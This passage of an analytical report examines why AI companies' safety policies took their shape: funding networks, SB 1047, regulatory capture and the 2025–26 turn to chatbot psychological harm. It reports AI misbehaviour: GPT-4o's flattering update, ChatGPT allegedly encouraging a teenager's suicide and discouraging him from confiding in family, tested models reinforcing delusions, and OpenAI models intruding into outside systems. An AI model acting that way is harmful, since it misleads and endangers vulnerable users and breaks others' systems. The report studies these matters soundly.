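According to Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions to study how such ideas spread. They argue that these activities hold together a community that combines moral convictions with its own ways of producing knowledge, and whose members go on to work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Ideas from a web forum could plausibly reach a company's safety team this way, but the study does not test whether any company would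 have written a different policy without the community.

Belief in existential risk also seems to have had little effect on the companies until models improved. In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg named an engineered pathogen as the century's second greatest risk, but DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy of language model risks did not mention biological weapons.

### Who paid for advice in Washington?

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October), reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy was a funder close to effective altruism, and most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows worked on AI and biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies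 and research organisations. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and a fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy was also connected to the companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. One of Open Philanthropy's programme officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

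Critics told Bordelon that the network was drawing Congress's attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked what the claims about long-term risk were based on and how likely they were to come true. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in fellows advising on matters their backers might profit from.

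Open Philanthropy replied that its OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. However, according to a 2022 document about the fellowship, it would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also welcomed ideological diversity, so it shows a preference for candidates with that interest but not a requirement.

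Horizon named many of the placements on its own website, so Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the influence covert. Still, an official in Washington could easily have missed the connection to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's money probably affected policy. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That October, RAND's head, Jason Matheny, told colleagues that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of the month. By then Matheny was also a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. RAND described him as financially disinterested and said that funders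 could not influence its findings.

RAND's later work gives some support to that defence. Its 12-team study of attack planning found no clear benefit from language models, a result that would not help anyone trying to spread alarm. Open Philanthropy had also provided nearly all the money for CSET, which tested how well GPT-3 could write propaganda, a harm that few people would call existential.

This evidence is more about influence on governments than on companies. The fellows advised legislators and officials, and the companies began their weapons testing before most of the events in the Politico report. The grant to OpenAI and the investment in Anthropic came early enough to influence the companies' safety policies, but nobody has shown that either led to a particular policy.

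### Would licences protect the large companies?

Critics usually accuse the companies of regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines this as policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Both conditions must hold, so it is not capture when a company persuades a government to adopt a rule that serves the public interest, even if the rule also helps the company.

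In 2023 the argument centred on licensing. Altman had urged Congress to require developers of advanced AI to obtain licences, and two senators had proposed a licensing scheme. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that only some companies could cope with licensing and that it would entrench them. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that the rules would instead burden rich companies, because start-ups build less dangerous systems and would not need a licence.

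Who is right depends on where the rules begin to apply. Suppose a licence costs $5 million per model. That adds 50 per cent to the cost of training a $10 million model but only 0.5 per cent to that of a $1 billion model, so Raji would be right about a licence that everyone needs. If models costing less than $100 million are exempt, the small developer pays nothing and the spokesperson's argument is much stronger. A growing company that reaches the threshold would still pay an extra 5 per cent, ten times the share that the developer of the $1 billion model pays.

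Anthropic did not support licensing, the rule that critics expected to protect it. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it looked like picking winners. Researchers at RAND recommended licences, and one of them had shared a proposal with about 40 congressional staff. Open Philanthropy's network and Anthropic, the company closest to it, therefore disagreed about licensing.

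In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interview sessions with experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed using policy to limit competition, and one of those thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that point.

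The experts worried more about companies deciding what policymakers discuss, a concern raised in 15 of the 17 interviews. One said that companies draw attention to generated text and images, so police and military uses of AI get less. Another thought that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors would then have to spend money to catch up.

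The rules that followed in Europe and California fit this last idea, since they cover mostly the same hazards as the companies' frameworks. But they count as capture only if they also harm the public, and it is hard to argue that testing whether models could help cause a pandemic does so. The interviews are also evidence only of what informed people suspected about the companies' intentions. Wei was a fellow at RAND, so the study had a link to an organisation involved in the dispute.

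The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a later project that used news coverage instead. It found 27 patterns of corporate influence, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. One of the most common arguments was that regulation stifles innovation. Companies that use this argument want fewer rules, which doesn't fit the theory that they exaggerate catastrophic risk because they want more.

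### A bill about the hazards the companies had named

The 2024 California bill SB 1047 tested what regulation the companies would accept. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* explains that the bill covered AI systems costing more than $100 million to develop. Developers would have had to test these systems for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down. Supporters gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of such risks, and these were also the main hazards in the companies' own frameworks.

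The bill exempted small developers, so it offered large companies little protection from start-ups. A company that believed in catastrophic risk should have supported it, or at least proposed something equally binding, while a company that wanted to talk about danger without accepting obligations should have opposed it.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it supported federal regulation instead and warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive companies out of the state. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Preferring national rules is reasonable, because 50 different state laws could be hard to follow. But OpenAI gave up nothing by preferring a federal law that did not exist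 to a state bill that was close to passing.

Anthropic had first offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. After legislators adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Google and Meta had also expressed concerns, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable for AI development.

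People who feared catastrophe but did not speak for a company were much less hesitant. Four professors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it did not create a licensing system (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). Two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's opposition to the bill (DailyAI, *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, 2024).

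Newsom vetoed the bill. The dispute is strong evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which large companies want strict rules because they can afford them. It supports the prediction that companies resist rules that bind them, though Anthropic was a partial exception. It also shows that the AI safety movement and the AI companies are different groups, even though many people have belonged to both. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio said in 2023 that control of AI by a few companies was the "number two problem" after existential risk.

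### Warnings before a share sale

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for binding rules. In June Dario Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that transparency was no longer enough, as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports. He had previously wanted to start with laws requiring companies to disclose their practices. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had called that gradual approach dangerously naive, given Amodei's own estimate that powerful AI was one or two years away. The criticism is fair, and a company that fully believed the estimate would probably have asked for more sooner.

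The companies' motives also became harder to separate because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News in September, the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. Experts and former government evaluators thought they were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms for their own safety procedures. The report also mentioned the coming midterm elections and the companies' need for capital.

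Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that existential risk was a more comfortable subject for the industry than the military use of AI, which already kills people. A shorter version of the same report, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, who thought the companies were building "a wall or a moat" with safety as the reason. He thought that looking like the safest bet attracts investors and suppliers of computing power, which smaller competitors then struggle to get.

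Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both replies have some force. Anthropic's requests go back at least to Amodei's Senate testimony in 2023, long before the share sale, and pausing training delays a company's work in a way that issuing a press statement does not. OpenAI's record is weaker because it opposed SB 1047.

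Restrictions on a product can serve both motives. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing to go public when it restricted Astra's hacking abilities. The restriction cost OpenAI some sales, but an investor might still welcome it because a cyberattack carried out with Astra could ruin the company.

A company's actions after it has raised investors' money are a better test of its motives. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and paused the general release of new advanced models 11 days later. If its caution had been mainly a way to sell shares, giving up revenue just after the sale would have been strange. The pause counts against that explanation, but it doesn't prove that the company believed in the risks, because it still had reasons to worry about lawsuits and regulators.

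Anthropic had also lost government work after a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. According to Vox Media, the Pentagon then agreed with OpenAI to use ChatGPT for classified work, apparently in Claude's place. That agreement would seemingly let the government analyse bulk data about Americans without a warrant. Anthropic's willingness to lose the contract suggests that it acts on some principles even when they are expensive, although surveillance is not an existential risk. Its record on catastrophic risk is less consistent, because in the same year it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

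The campaign against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fits the strategic explanation best. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that this could amount to regulatory capture. Amodei answers that a developer cannot withdraw a model or repair its safeguards after releasing the weights. He is right, and would be even if Anthropic had no competitors. But safety and profit are both reasons to support closer scrutiny of open models, so the companies' support can't show which of the two they care about.

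### Explanations that need neither motive

As models became more capable, even a company with no interest in existential risk or regulatory strategy might have started testing whether its model could help someone make weapons once it could answer expert questions. Growing capability explains the timing well, including the shift towards cyberattacks in 2026. It doesn't explain why OpenAI kept biology on its list and dropped persuasion, even though the experimental evidence was better for persuasion.

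The focus on weapons is easier to understand as politics. Democrats and Republicans disagree about which speech is offensive and who should police it, but neither party wants amateurs to make a virus. A company that blocks insults may be accused of censorship by one side, but almost nobody objects when it blocks recipes for nerve gas. This would explain why weapons stayed on the government's list under both Biden and Trump, and why xAI, which had wanted Grok to be unafraid of giving offence, signed the White House accord of 2026.

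Political agreement can't explain everything either, because few politicians had heard of models that copy themselves when concern about them began. There is also little direct evidence that companies focused on weapons because the subject was politically safe, and they continued to train their models to avoid insults.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share a technological determinism, expecting superintelligence to transform society whatever institutions do. The critics therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change more slowly than models, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

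Their argument helps explain the companies' choice of remedy more than their choice of hazard. If the model determines the outcome, it makes sense to put most of the effort into thresholds, filters and pauses. Someone who thinks that laboratories, suppliers and hospitals also matter would spend more on screening orders for synthetic DNA or preparing for an outbreak. The first view is also flattering to the companies, because it makes their decisions the most important ones. Kapoor and colleagues have an interest too, since the essay announces a research organisation they founded to develop the alternative.

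### Four companies with different reasons

The explanations fit some companies much better than others.

| Company | First framework | SB 1047 in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Asked for binding rules and paused the release of new advanced models |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for regulation and independent tests, and paused some training |
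| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Its parent company expressed concerns | Some staff asked for a way to slow development |
| Meta | February 2025 | Warned that it would hurt development in California | Its chief executive argued for wide access, while some staff asked for a way to slow development |

Belief in existential risk explains Anthropic's conduct better than it explains the other companies'. Anthropic had the closest ties to people who feared catastrophe, wrote the first framework and made some real sacrifices. The prediction that it would keep its policies despite those sacrifices was only partly right, because it weakened several promises as they came due. It also supported SB 1047 less enthusiastically than the professors did.

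Both explanations fit OpenAI at different times. Altman's fears predate the company, and its experts tested GPT-4 for weapons risks before any government asked. But OpenAI objected when California proposed to make such testing compulsory. It asked for regulation in 2026 after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so new evidence may have changed some minds. That September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once someone grasps the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A rule that slows every developer equally would also preserve OpenAI's market position, so it is easier for OpenAI to support than pausing alone.

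The evidence on Google DeepMind is thinner. Legg's early views suggest a belief in existential risk, but the company published its framework only after the first international summit, and Google was among SB 1047's critics. Google DeepMind may have acted on what some of its founders had long thought only because models improved and outsiders applied pressure.

Meta's conduct is the hardest to explain by belief in existential risk. It published its framework only after promising one at the Seoul summit, which looks more like a response to governments and competitors. It also gave away model weights, which is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of misuse. On 28 July 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The same day,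 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a petition asking the US government to develop international tools for slowing AI down. The signatories included Meta employees, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

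## Why did psychological harm return to assistant policies in 2025?

The companies' frameworks deal mainly with people who might use a model to hurt others. In 2025 developers also had to write rules to protect users themselves, often in friendly conversations where nobody was trying to misuse the model.

This worry is older than language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy repeated the warning about human-like systems. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife. Microsoft said long sessions could confuse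 the model and limited conversations to five turns. Many users called the result useless, and Microsoft later raised the limit to 30.

In 2025, assistant policies returned to an older concern about a person's relationship with the machine. They had never stopped covering suicide. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and respond with sympathy, an approach that treats self-harm as dangerous content.

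### Two lawsuits and a flattering update

Character.AI runs a service where people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over her 14-year-old son's death by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the characters and withdrawn from his life, and that the company had designed its product to have this effect. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed but did not decide whether the claims were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on what part the chatbot had played.

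In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in court that Adam had misused the service and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

In April 2025, between the two lawsuits, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI described this failure itself, which makes it a different kind of evidence from the lawsuits. The following week, the company wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and that this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its pre-release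 checks.

OpenAI had started to change its policy before the Raines sued, but the lawsuit probably made it move faster. On the day they filed, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. It said it had planned to wait until after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had made it important to share more now. A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models.

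The reported cases also involved adults. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, mentions a 76-year-old man who never came home from a trip to "visit" a Meta chatbot persona, and a father of three who became convinced he had discovered a threat to Canadian national security. A few such cases can show that this kind of harm is possible, but not how often it happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

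### How approval turns into agreement

Preference training rewards a model for answers that people favour, and people often favour agreement. This can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or agrees with users at the expense of good advice. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

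A small change in the weights of the reward signals can make a model more flattering. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If user ratings make up a tenth of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 points. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by half a point, and training makes the model more flattering. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

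The usual product tests won't catch sycophancy, because users like it. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to prefer it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found the same preference in experiments where people discussed a personal conflict with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, which may have been because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. The experiments measured only what people said they would do, so some may have apologised later anyway.

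### What a single question can't show

Most earlier safety tests sent a model one prompt and graded one answer, so they were poorly suited to finding harm that builds up over weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned intent, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

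Even if a model's replies don't get worse as a conversation goes on, a longer conversation gives it more chances to fail. If each reply independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of being seriously wrong, the model will score about 99.5 per cent on a test with one reply per conversation. But about 63 per cent of 200-reply conversations (1 − 0.995^200) will contain at least one such failure.

In other cases, no single reply breaks a rule. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully reports being invincible and able to drive around the clock. Responding with curiosity may encourage a person who is having a manic episode. The right answer depends on recognizing that the good mood and lack of sleep together may indicate mania.

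Researchers have since built tests with longer conversations, usually by having one model play the user. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes SIM-VAIL, which combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want from the conversation. The researchers held 810 conversations with nine chatbots and found that they could reinforce harmful patterns. Each conversation had at most ten turns, which is short compared with months of daily use. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that, in tests by the company Mpathic, six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

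*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) extends the idea to 60 sessions with the same simulated user. The researchers insert a crisis, have the user later insist that all is well without giving a reason, and check whether the assistant simply accepts this. An assistant could pass every one-message test about suicide and still fail here, because the later messages sound reassuring.

### Counting people in distress

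In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of psychological trouble in their conversations. Clinicians helped it write detailed guides to what these conversations look like, which it then applied to its traffic. The table gives the estimates and the company's measurements of its improved model.

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
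|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

A rate of 0.15 per cent is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users, though the groups overlap. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill, because many people have such symptoms without using a chatbot and OpenAI had no comparison group.

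The shares are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that finding most cases of something so rare requires accepting some false alarms. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are at risk. A system that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.06 per cent of everyone else will flag about 1,500 people. The estimated share would be 0.15 per cent when the true share is 0.10 per cent, and two in five of the people flagged would not be at risk.

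OpenAI's automated tests showed larger improvements than clinicians' ratings did. In the automated test for emotional reliance, the failure rate fell from 50 to 3 per cent, a drop of 94 per cent, while clinicians counted only 42 per cent fewer undesired answers. The clinicians would be expected to find the larger drop, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had described as worse in this respect than the first GPT-5, the baseline for the automated test. The two evaluations also used different conversations, and OpenAI chose hard cases for both. Still, the clinicians' figure is safer to rely on, because OpenAI trained the model on its own guides and then graded it against them.

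OpenAI's addition of emotional reliance and mental health to its standard tests may matter more than any of these percentages. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists both in the same table column as hate, extremism and illicit content. In April the company had no sycophancy test that could have stopped a launch, but by October its staff would see a score for emotional reliance before each new release.

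### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Company figures count worrying conversations. Randomised trials can show whether chatbots change how people feel, and their results are mixed.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run at MIT with OpenAI. Researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person a format (text or one of two voices) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or open-ended). People who used it longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after accounting for how they started. But participants chose how long to chat, so something else could have caused both the longer use and the loneliness.

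The results for the conditions the researchers assigned were less alarming. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. Those assigned voice did a little better than those assigned text, though this advantage disappeared with heavy use. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group over the month, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the drop could be due to the season as easily as to ChatGPT.

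In a trial published in November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They blocked more than 30 services in participants' browsers. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day (p = 0.03), which would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. The trial found no significant effect on mood or wider psychological wellbeing.

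Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may explain some of the effect.

Most of these people were not looking for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent, and a fifth had never used AI socially. The most likely explanation is that people ask ChatGPT questions they would otherwise ask someone else. About 8 per cent of those who described their two weeks mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues instead. The effect did not vary with minutes of daily use, but it was larger for people who had had an account for longer. If this explanation is right, better answers to people in crisis won't prevent the effect, because the answers don't cause it.

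Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to one helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. The long-term effects may be worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people.

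None of these trials studied the people in the lawsuits. A study of a thousand mostly healthy adults would include only one or two with the signs that OpenAI found in 0.15 per cent of its users, so the average effect could be near zero even if a few people were seriously harmed.

### Fifty thousand simulated conversations

Simulated users let researchers study such rare cases without putting anyone at risk. On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of 77 model variants from May 2024 to July 2026. Transluce generated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

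The newer models almost never endorsed suicide and more often helped the user reach another person. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were difficult cases by design, so these rates are weak evidence of how often real users encounter the problem. The rates are still good for comparing models, and the improvement is too large to be explained by chance differences in wording.

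Most remaining failures occur when a model treats the user's situation as a task. Recent models still helped with fiction about suicide when the details suggested the story was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly combined good and bad behaviour in the same answer, recommending support and then supplying what the user had asked for. Scoring answers by whether they mention a hotline would not detect these failures.

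OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to their models, which made the simulated users more realistic. Transluce also found that consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions sold to programmers, apart from their banners with crisis resources. By then, the older models were available only in the programmers' version, so people who used them in ChatGPT in 2024 may have received somewhat different answers.

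### Regulators and state lawsuits

Governments influenced the later course of this change more than its start. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' attention. The order opened a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

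California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, took effect the following January. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, and leaves out tools such as customer service bots. Operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a published protocol for suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services
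- remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take steps to keep sexually explicit images and suggestions from those children

People harmed by a violation can sue. The law has specific rules on crises and disclosure but none against flattery, so an assistant that agreed with everything a lonely adult believed could comply with all four duties.

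The states then turned to laws written for ordinary products. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (The News International, 2026) adds the claim that ChatGPT fosters emotional dependence. No court had ruled on these allegations by early December.

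*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. Florida had been the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Consumer law helps the states because they can argue that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, which is easier to prove than that a conversation caused a death.

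OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers. It said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day. The average is weak evidence because the concern is about a few very heavy users. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants averaged about 5 minutes a day, but the heaviest user spent almost 28.

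### Support, privacy and teenagers

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families, wants companies to fix the limitations of their chatbots' mental health support or switch it off for teenagers. The objection is that some teenagers would then have nobody to talk to. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12 per cent used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. A chatbot can also work as treatment. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Therabot, built at Dartmouth College, as the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. But its makers designed it for therapy, so its success is not much evidence about general-purpose assistants.

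Human care is an imperfect standard too. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) points out that about half of those who die by suicide were already receiving psychiatric care, and that most deny suicidal intent when asked. A chatbot that misses a warning sign may do no worse than a clinician, but it does worse if it also agrees with a user who says their family doesn't care.

Restrictions can have drawbacks for adults as well. In a post on 14 October 2025, quoted in HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards*, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive", which made it less useful or enjoyable to many users without mental health problems, and that it would relax the limits. People who have grown attached to an AI companion may also suffer when a company changes or withdraws it, and *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that developers should assess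 this risk separately.

These are good reasons not to cut people off, but few of the new rules do that. OpenAI trained its model to keep talking to someone who prefers it to real people, while telling them that it can't replace those people. A user who needs support loses little from this. Microsoft's 2023 limit of five turns per conversation took much more away from all users.

Privacy is the harder problem, because a company can notice a user's decline over several weeks only by examining weeks of private conversation, and it can treat children differently only by finding out which users are children. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the rules OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. The company estimates whether a user is under 18 from behaviour and other signals, and keeps checking as new signals arrive. An adult wrongly classed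 as a teenager can confirm their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

The October limits are mostly about violence. ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question seems harmless. For users of any age, it will give less detail about past mass attacks and may end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

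OpenAI's policy in August 2025 was that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to someone else, but it did not refer users at risk of harming themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. There is a good case for this distinction, because people who expect a visit from the police may stop telling the chatbot what is wrong, and then neither the model nor anyone else can direct them to help.

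## Did attention to catastrophic hazards push other harms aside?

Company rules began to cover psychological harm again after lawsuits and a failed update. Critics had argued for years that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from other everyday harms, such as discrimination. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

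The complaint that attention to catastrophic hazards pushed other harms aside can mean that the public stopped worrying about present harms, that companies stopped testing for them, or that governments stopped enforcing rules against them. Any of these could be true without the others.

### What readers of doomsday headlines worried about

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as biased decisions, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ only in subject.

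The stories about human survival made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The stories did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this result. Participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones regardless of what they had read.

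This is good evidence against the claim about the public, though five short items can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. It is of little use for judging the effect on budgets, because a company can't assign the same week of a researcher's time to both virology and bias, even though a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

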